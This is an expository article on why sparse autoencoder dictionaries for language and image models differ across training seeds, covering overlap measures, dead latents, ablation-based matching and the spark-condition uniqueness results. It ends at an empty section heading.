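# Non-uniqueness of Sparse Dictionaries Across Seeds and Training Runs

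## Sparse autoencoders and what can differ between training runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of its use on language models. Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same signals can learn different dictionaries if their starting weights differ. Researchers therefore call SAE dictionaries non-unique, or unstable across seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random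 choices).

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, the vector that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 768 entries. Each layer also contains a feedforward block, or MLP, whose activations researchers study in the same way.

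Reading such a vector one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. On the linear picture, a feature (a concept or property that the network represents) has a fixed direction v in the space of activations, and an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of the features present:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

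*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea that features are directions with a familiar example from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This idea is an approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists counterexamples in which several interacting subspaces carry a feature or the representation is irreducibly nonlinear.

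A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model clearly represents more than 768 concepts. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear weakly present. This causes little error as long as two features seldom occur together.

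This arrangement is called superposition, and high-dimensional spaces have far more room for it than the plane. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that n dimensions hold at least e^(cε²n) unit vectors, for some constant c, whose pairwise inner products are all within ε of zero. The number of almost-perpendicular directions that fit therefore grows exponentially with n. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

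If the hypothesis holds, the list of directions must be "overcomplete", meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, each activation has one set of weights over 768 independent directions, but infinitely many over 10,000 directions. Elhage and colleagues pointed to sparse coding, an older technique from neuroscience and signal processing, which looks for a dictionary of directions that can rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Sparsity is then the criterion for choosing among the infinitely many sets of weights, but nothing guarantees in advance that only one will meet it.

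### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does sparse coding with two matrices. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is the code. Each of its entries belongs to one latent, and each latent owns a row of E, which detects something in the activation, and a column of D, which writes a direction back. The columns of D together are the dictionary, and their number is its width. A latent is a part of the SAE; a feature is whatever in the language model the latent is supposed to represent, and the two can come apart. Classical sparse coding searches afresh for the best code for every input. The SAE learns an encoder that produces the code in one step, which is what makes the method affordable on billions of activations.

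Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of the code, and λ sets the price. Counting the nonzero entries would express the goal more directly, but the count does not move when the weights change slightly, so gradient descent learns nothing from it. The substitute, called an L1 penalty, has a side effect known as shrinkage. Take a single latent that ought to output the value a. The loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent systematically undershoots. Several later designs enforce sparsity in ways that avoid this:

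- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original design, charges for total activation, and the researcher tunes λ.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and zeroes the rest, which leaves reconstruction error as the whole loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on GPT-4.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spreads the same budget over a whole batch, so a complicated input may use more than k latents and a simple one fewer.
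- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes the others.
- Gated SAEs decide in one computation whether a latent is on and in another how strongly.

### Which differences are trivial

An SAE's latents have no particular order, so comparing the weights of two SAEs trained on the same activations entry by entry doesn't show whether they learned the same thing. Latent 17 in one run may be latent 20,412 in the next. Paulo and Belrose (2026) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by shuffling the latents of an SAE. Permuting the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way changes the weight matrices but not the function they compute. Any comparison between SAEs therefore has to pair up their latents first.

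The other harmless freedom is the scale of each latent. In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a latent's encoder row and offset by a positive number s and dividing its decoder column by s leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But this rescaling changes the L1 penalty. Without a constraint on scale, training would lower the loss by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, without making the SAE any sparser. The standard recipe prevents this by fixing every decoder column at length one, which also removes the freedom to rescale.

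In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) count two dictionaries D and D′ as equivalent when D′ = DPS, where P reorders the columns and S multiplies each by a nonzero number. That number can be negative, so they also treat a flipped sign as trivial. This is permissive for a ReLU SAE, because its activations cannot be negative and a latent with a reversed decoder column therefore writes the opposite of what the original wrote.

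Two dictionaries can also differ in ways that relabelling their latents cannot fix. One may contain a direction that is not close to any in the other. A narrow SAE may have one latent for "bank" where a wider one has separate latents for investment banks and river banks, which researchers call feature splitting. A latent for words that begin with S may also fail to activate on "short" because a more specific latent covers that case instead. This is called feature absorption, and it may happen in one run but not the other.

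These differences are hard to judge from the loss. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE limited to one active latent per input. It could reconstruct every input perfectly by spreading latents densely across the whole space, but its dictionary would contain no structure.

### What can vary, and what dead latents do to the count

Retraining an SAE can mean several different experiments. The mildest changes only the initial weights, as Paulo and Belrose did by training SAEs on the same text in the same order with different seeds. Runs can also differ in the order of the batches, the source of the training text, or hyperparameters such as λ, k, the learning rate or the length of training. If they differ in width, some latents in the wider SAE will have no one-to-one match, however well the two runs agree. The language model stays fixed in all of these experiments.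 Retraining it is a separate matter because that would change the activations themselves.

A single seed can control both the starting weights and the shuffling of the data, so papers do not always separate the two. SAEs can also share a seed without readers knowing. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team behind it that every SAE started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group could match latents between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

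Some latents stop firing altogether during training. In a ReLU SAE, once a latent outputs zero on every input, it receives no gradient from the loss above, so its weights stop changing. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, and they cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their own largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

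An overlap figure for two SAEs means little unless we know whether it includes dead latents. A dead latent's direction depends more on its initialization than on the data, so there is no reason to expect dead latents to match across runs with different seeds. If two SAEs each had 34 million latents, 12 million of them alive, and every living latent had an exact match in the other SAE, the overlap across all latents would still be only about 35%. When two runs share initial weights, dead latents can instead inflate the overlap, because those that died early may remain close to the same starting point and be counted as matches.

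### The hope of a complete list

Much of the interest in this topic comes from a goal that Elhage and colleagues set out before anyone had applied SAEs to large language models. They wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a network, because a complete list would allow statements about everything the network might do. They hoped to show that deception features take no part in particular circuits, the sub-networks that carry out particular computations. They did not expect to show that a model has no deception features, since a model that represents the world will represent deception too. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes the goal as making claims like "a model will never lie". He suggests that a complete set of features might offer a way to approach such claims, but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

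Claims of that kind hold only for the features on the list. If a second run finds a genuine feature that the first run missed, the first list was incomplete, and a safety check that relied on it alone could have missed the feature that mattered. According to Paulo and Belrose, the hope presupposes that a network has a single objective decomposition and that SAEs can find it. Song and colleagues describe the common aspiration similarly, as a unique and complete canonical set of features that cannot be divided further.

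The idea that agreement between dictionaries could be evidence of their correctness dates from the first use of SAEs on transformers. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. On artificial activations built from known directions, a plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered those directions almost completely. The true directions in a real model are unknown, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes. For each latent in the smaller dictionary, they took the highest cosine similarity to any latent in the larger one, then averaged these values. They reasoned that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way for it to be right.

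The agreement did not appear on a small six-layer transformer, where dictionaries of different sizes often held quite different features. The three researchers offered mostly mundane explanations, such as noise, too little training or dictionaries that were still too small. They also suggested that a feature in a real model might correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one. One of the three later wrote that he strongly suspected undertraining.

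In a 2024 study of GPT-2 small, the similarity of features across seeds depended on what the SAE was trained to do. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the model's residual stream with an L1 penalty and found that two seeds gave similar features. Paulo and Belrose put the shared portion above 90% in this and one other early GPT-2 study. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the model's final predictions instead of the activation itself, and with that objective two seeds gave quite different features. The features were similar again when they added a term that kept the activations of later layers close to the original.

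It may also have depended on dictionary size, though dead latents complicate the comparison. Paulo and Belrose point out that the early results came from dictionaries that had fewer latents than theirs and used ReLU instead of TopK. Braun and colleagues' SAEs started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. But Braun and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 500,000 tokens, and only about 26,000 were still alive in the SAE they examined most closely. Counting only live latents, that SAE was the smaller dictionary.

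In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B and differing only in the seed, shared just 30% of their features.

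## How the overlap between two dictionaries is measured

The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B depends on a rule for deciding when two latents count as the same. Other researchers use other rules, and some report an average similarity instead of a percentage. Most of the measures start from the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. If latent i in one dictionary has decoder vector dᵢ and latent j in the other has decoder vector d′ⱼ, then

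cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) = dᵢ·d′ⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between two latents is 1 if they write in the same direction, 0 if their directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If each dictionary has m latents, comparing every latent in one with every latent in the other gives an m × m table of similarities. There are several ways to reduce this table to one number.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

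Suppose dictionaries A and B have only three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The simplest measure is the one that Conjecture used in 2022, the average of the highest value in each row. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, call it the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

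MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

The row maxima are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, so MMCS is 0.75. Starting from B instead gives column maxima of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, which average 0.72. The measure therefore depends on which dictionary comes first, unless researchers combine the two directions, as Jedryszek and Crook do in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026).

A bigger problem is that A1 and A2 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour. MMCS counts both matches in full, although B has only one latent that matches them. In an extreme case, every latent in A could be close to the same latent in B, and the score would be high even if the rest of B had no counterpart in A.

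Hungarian matching avoids this by pairing each latent in A with a different latent in B. Among all such pairings π, it finds the one with the largest total similarity:

maximise Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

Of the six possible pairings, the one with the highest total matches A1 with B2 (0.80), A2 with B1 (0.90) and A3 with B3 (0.40), for a total of 2.10 and an average of 0.70. Pairing A1 with B1 gives a higher value for that pair, 0.95, but it leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30 and lowers the total to 1.65.

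Hungarian matching takes far longer than looking up nearest neighbours because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Brzozowski and Chung therefore use nearest neighbours to follow two runs throughout training and use Hungarian matching only at the end.

The algorithm pairs every latent, even when the match is poor, so a pair is not evidence of a shared feature. Because it optimises the total, it may also pair a latent with one that is not its closest match, as it does with A1.

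Song and colleagues average the similarities of the matched pairs to get their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

In the example, PW-MCC is 0.70. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average it over all pairs. The vertical bars discard the sign, which they treat as trivial. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call the same calculation "dictionary cosine similarity" in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Brzozowski and Chung keep the sign and subtract the average from 1 to get a distance, so their 0.20 corresponds roughly to a PW-MCC of 0.80. Song and colleagues warn that a high PW-MCC is no evidence that explanations of the latents are faithful to the model, since two runs can agree on a dictionary that misdescribes it.

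On real dictionaries, the choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the sets of latents matched under each rule. The two sets had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.978, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents hardly changed between the two rules. When a latent had a closer neighbour than its Hungarian partner, that neighbour already belonged to another pair.

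This is probably because conflicts like the one over B1 are uncommon. B1 can be that close to both A1 and A2 only if A1 and A2 are fairly similar to each other, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that near-duplicates within a dictionary were very rare in its SAEs.

### Counting shared latents

To get an overlap percentage, researchers choose a threshold, usually 0.7, and count the latents whose match scores above it. Two of the three latents in the example pass at 0.7, whether we use nearest neighbours or Hungarian pairs. At 0.85, two still pass with nearest neighbours, but only one passes with Hungarian pairs, because Hungarian matching pairs A1 with B2, which scores 0.80.

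A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for "the same direction". Suppose two latents in A are perpendicular and a latent in B lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.707, so it matches both under the nearest-neighbour rule.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also uses the encoder vectors. They initialize each SAE's decoder as the transpose of its encoder, but the two can diverge during training. They run Hungarian matching twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. By this rule, two of their Pythia 160M SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

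Some of their evidence supports a cutoff in this region. The similarities fell into two clusters, and the average cosine was 0.72 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others. Paulo and Belrose also compared explanations that another language model had written for matched latents. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In a pair with a cosine of 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. But these examples overstate the contrast, because they picked pairs above 0.7 in which both explanations scored well and pairs below 0.7 in which one scored well and the other badly.

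*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The average matched decoder cosine was 0.454. In a similar comparison with a different type of SAE, one pair with moderate cosines matched a latent for medical words to one for mathematical expressions and code. The two matchings can therefore often agree on a partner even when the paired latents represent different things, so the rule needs the cosine threshold as well.

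A high decoder cosine can also be misleading. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and applied three measures to the same dictionaries. MMCS was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a neighbour in the other dictionary with a cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's rule. One could describe these runs as sharing half of their latents or almost none, depending on the measure.

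### Why a mean of 0.8 can go with an overlap of 40%

Song and colleagues reported a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models, while Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 42%. The two studies used different SAEs, but even a single pair of dictionaries could produce both numbers.

Two pairs of dictionaries can have the same mean cosine but very different overlaps, because latents that fall just short of the threshold contribute to the mean but don't count toward the overlap. Suppose 40% of latents have an exact copy in the other run and the remaining 60% have a partner with a cosine of 0.67. The mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.80, and the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 is 40%. If every latent instead had a partner with a cosine of 0.80, the mean would be the same but the overlap would be 100%. A mean of 0.80 guarantees only that at least a third of latents pass 0.7.

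In Lim and colleagues' three runs of SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, the mean cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was 0.79, but only about 64% of latents had a neighbour above 0.7 in both of the other runs.

### How often one latent reappears

MMCS, PW-MCC and the overlap percentage all describe a pair of dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each latent, so they trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They picked one as the anchor and checked, for each of its latents, how many of the N = 95 other dictionaries contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is that count divided by N:

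p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs k in which maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7) / N

A latent counts as stable if p̂, the fraction of comparison runs in which it has a match, is at least 0.95, and as unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most 4. The rest belong to neither group.

These cutoffs have a large effect on the reported overlap. In the main experiment, on GPT-2, the mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so comparing the anchor with one other run would, on average, find matches for about 75% of the anchor's latents. But only 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they nearly always reappeared.

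Calling a latent "stable" also requires less evidence when there are fewer runs. Lim and colleagues used the same matching rule with three SAEs in their main experiments and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass that test 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), but it would almost never have a match in 91 of 95 runs.

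Reappearance probability has some of the same limitations as MMCS. It uses only the decoder, and several latents in the anchor dictionary can match the same latent in another dictionary.

### Chance levels

Two unrelated dictionaries do not have an MMCS of zero. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. MMCS, however, takes the best of many candidates. The largest of n such cosines is approximately

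√(2 ln n / d)

For n = 32,768 and d = 768 this comes to 0.16. The formula runs slightly high, and the average is closer to 0.15.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates the chance level from the distribution of the largest value in a random sample. The predictions were within 0.03% of measured baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, with 128-dimensional activations, TopK SAEs reached an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Chance was therefore about 0.30, twice the level for GPT-2 small, so raw MMCS values from models of different widths are not comparable.

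*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every score next to the chance level for the same measure. In its runs with limited compute, decoder similarities were within 1.5% of chance even though reconstruction appeared to have converged.

Chance matches are much less of a problem for overlap percentages. In 768 dimensions, the probability that any of 32,768 random directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a given latent is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Lim and colleagues checked this on two trained dictionaries by randomly rotating one of them, which preserves the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

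Random directions are a weak baseline, because two SAEs could agree due to how SAEs are trained or crude properties of the activations, without having found anything the language model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, so the procedure does not produce stable latents by itself.

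### Activations that are not centred on zero

The average activation of a language model can be far from zero, which can inflate cosine similarities. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to the stars in a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even if they are far from each other.

When activations from layer 6 of Pythia 160M were grouped into clusters, the mean cosine between cluster centres was 0.362. Subtracting the average activation first reduced it to 0.002. On DINOv2, an image model, the same subtraction reduced it from 0.298 to −0.001.

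A short calculation shows where the excess comes from. Write two centres as μ + u and μ + v, where μ is the average activation and u and v are perpendicular and equally long. Their cosine is

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖u‖²)

A cosine of 0.362 therefore means that the shared part μ supplies about 36% of each centre's squared length. This makes the centres look alike even though u and v, the parts that distinguish them, are orthogonal.

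This matters most for dictionaries whose decoder vectors stay near the average activation. The main example is archetypal SAEs, which build decoder vectors as weighted averages of cluster centres. The problem is part of a dispute over their stability. An ordinary SAE has a learned offset that can absorb μ, so its decoder vectors can describe departures from the average. Brzozowski and Chung measured cluster centres, not trained latents, so 0.36 is not an estimate of how much a typical study overstates overlap. Subtracting the average before training takes little work and removes the doubt about whether it inflates the overlap.

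### Thresholds and dead latents

Raising the threshold always lowers the overlap, but it doesn't necessarily change how methods rank. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. As it rose, the share of stable latents fell for every type, but the ranking stayed the same. Conclusions about which SAE is more stable are therefore less sensitive to the threshold than any single percentage is. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, along with the mean and median, to avoid relying on one cutoff.

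A fixed threshold may also be too strict for some dictionaries. Lim and colleagues noticed that latents within a dictionary were less similar to one another at higher k. They replaced 0.7 with a separate threshold for each k, set so that only 5% of comparisons with randomly chosen latents would pass. At k = 256, this raised the share of matches from 1–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The corresponding range for k = 64 and k = 128 was 65.7–83.5%, so the threshold accounted for only a small part of the difference between k = 256 and the lower values.

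Dead latents accounted for another part. At k = 256, 69% of latents never fired, and only 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of those that fired. At k = 64, where almost no latents were dead, about 64% of those that fired were stable.

Researchers also define live latents differently. Lim and colleagues counted a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. Jedryszek and Crook counted it as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors was above 0.1. In one of their MNIST experiments, which penalised large weights, the strict overlap was 12.5% across all latents and 22.5% across those live by this definition.

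How studies treat dead latents may explain a disagreement about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung report that people publicly discussing Paulo and Belrose's paper suggested different rates of dead latents as a partial explanation.

Attempts to revive dead latents during training can also distort the comparison. Liu found that resampling them raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without resampling. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have given a high score unrelated to what the SAEs had learned.

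### Comparing when latents are active

A decoder vector shows what a latent writes but not when it is active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copied an SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among its latents. Every decoder vector still had an exact counterpart, so MMCS and PW-MCC would both be 1. But the latents responded to the wrong inputs, and none of 640 matched pairs had similar effects on the model.

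Nelson and colleagues therefore compare the codes directly. They pair the latents by Hungarian matching on the decoder vectors, renumber the second SAE accordingly and run both SAEs on the same inputs. If S is the set of latents active in the first SAE on an input and S′ is the renumbered set for the second, the overlap of the codes is

IoU = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

They also measure the distance between the codes z and z′, relative to the average length of a code:

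error = ‖z − Πz′‖ / mean ‖z‖

where Π does the renumbering and corrects any flipped signs.

For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the mean decoder cosine was 0.813, but the IoU was only 0.398 and the error was 0.492. Each SAE had 40 active latents per input, so an IoU of 0.398 means that about 23 of one SAE's 40 active latents had their matched partners active in the other. Part of the low overlap must come from latents that have no good partner, since the matching pairs every latent regardless. Differences between the encoders can also lower the overlap, and Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still produce different codes.

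The two code measures can also rank SAEs differently. Nelson and colleagues built a variant that computes its code in several steps. It had a slightly lower IoU than the TopK SAE (0.375 against 0.398) but a much lower error (0.297 against 0.492). IoU counts a barely active latent as much as a strongly active one, while large activations dominate the error. Two runs that agree on the strong activations but differ on the weak ones will therefore have a small error despite a low IoU.

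Another method is to correlate the activations of the two latents in each matched pair over a large sample of text. For stable latents, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 with the matched latent and at most 0.03 with the second-closest latent in the other dictionary. This is good evidence that a match above 0.7 in these SAEs usually identifies the right counterpart rather than a neighbouring direction. They didn't test unstable latents. Correlation also ignores scale, so a latent whose activation is always twice its partner's would still have a correlation of 1.

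### Comparing what latents do

A high correlation between two latents does not show that they have the same effect on the model. Researchers can test this by removing each latent's contribution in turn and comparing the results (ablation), or by replacing one latent's contribution with the other's (substitution). Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that uses both tests to evaluate different ways of matching latents.

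One of the matching methods in that submission is optimal transport, which measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into another. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses it to compare latents from different layers of one model. It represents each latent by the 500 activation vectors on which it is most active, and compares these sets instead of the decoder vectors.

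Li's study gives detailed results for ablation across seeds. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP and paired their latents by Hungarian matching. For each pair, he removed one latent's contribution and recorded the change δ in the model's output, then did the same with its partner to get δ′. The output error, summed over images, is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

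A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect.

| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass the ablation test |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 79% | 70% |

In these settings, no pair passed if either cosine was 0.7 or lower, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches at random. But many pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed, including 208 of 512 in layer 6 of DINOv2.

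The reason becomes clear from what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE operates. A latent's contribution on each token is its activation times its decoder vector, which has length one. Let c be the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations across tokens, and r the length of the partner's list divided by that of the original. Expanding the squared difference between the contributions and dividing by the squared size of the original gives

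layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The error is zero only if c, ρ and r are all 1. For given c and ρ, it is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error below 0.25 therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions. By Li's standard, the usual threshold of 0.7 is much too low for treating two latents as interchangeable. When he fitted thresholds to predict the ablation results, he got 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

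The layer error predicted the outcome of the ablation test better than the two cosines did, with 23 to 34 mistakes per 2,560 pairs compared with 57 to 86. It can't fully replace the test, though, because later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images Li had not used before.

One-to-one matching could also fail because one latent in one run corresponds to several in another. Li tested for this by approximating each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs in which at least one cosine was 0.7 or lower, and at most 11 of them passed with the help of this replacement, so splitting of this kind explains few of the failures.

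It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. Li trained each set of SAEs on only 4,000 images. The SAEs for layer 6 of DINOv2 had an average of 552 of their 6,144 latents active per token, compared with 40 in Nelson and colleagues' SAEs.

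## Mathematical results on when a sparse dictionary is unique

Training can succeed twice and still return two different dictionaries, because the activations may fit many dictionaries equally well. Suppose the activations are points spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three latents, only one of which may be active on each input. The best arrangement puts the three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart, so that every point lies within 60 degrees of one of them. The SAE reconstructs a point by projecting it onto the nearest decoder vector. If the angle between them is θ, the squared error is sin²θ, and its average over all angles up to a = π/3 (60 degrees) is

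1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a) ≈ 0.293

Rotating the three decoder vectors together by 60 degrees leaves this error unchanged because the circle is rotationally symmetric. Each old vector then lies halfway between two new ones, so its cosine with the nearest is only 0.5. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no latents. Every smaller rotation also gives the same error, so the initial weights determine which dictionary a run learns, and more data would not change that.

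PW-MCC would not detect the difference, because it ignores signs. After a 60-degree rotation, every old vector has an exact opposite among the new ones, so the score is 1.

With six decoder vectors, the error falls to 0.087 and is again the same at every rotation. But no vector can now be more than 30 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so the cosine is at least 0.87 and every latent counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7. The same happens with four vectors, where the largest possible gap is 45 degrees, with a cosine of 0.71. Crowding can therefore produce a high overlap. Random directions in 768 dimensions are much too far apart for this, but it could happen where a model's activations follow a curve inside a small subspace.

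### The spark condition

The main mathematical results assume that a true dictionary exists, unlike in the circle example. Every activation is exactly x = Dz, where D is an unknown dictionary with m columns and z is a code with at most k nonzero entries (a k-sparse code). The question is whether a different dictionary of the same width could also reproduce all the data with k-sparse codes.

A dictionary can reconstruct the data exactly without being unique. For example, if the data lie on a circle and two latents may be active at once, three evenly spaced decoder vectors can reproduce every point exactly, whatever their rotation. Any two of these vectors span the plane, so one cannot tell from the data which pair produced a point.

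The spark condition excludes such cases. It requires that two different k-sparse codes never produce the same activation:

Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries. Three evenly spaced vectors in a plane have a spark of 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The circle therefore meets the spark condition with one active latent, but exact reconstruction needs two, and with two the condition fails.

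In n dimensions, any n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so k can be at most n/2. SAEs are usually far below this limit. For example, 40 active latents need only 80 dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 768. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary meets the condition once n is at least 2k.

Checking whether a particular dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as dictionaries grow. A dictionary with 4,096 columns has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns to check. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) mention a substitute that is easier to compute, the mutual coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. If μ(2k − 1) is below 1, every set of 2k columns is linearly independent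 and the spark condition holds. For k = 40, however, every absolute cosine would have to be below 0.013. Even a random dictionary in 768 dimensions fails this test, although it almost certainly meets the spark condition.

### The uniqueness theorem and how much data it needs

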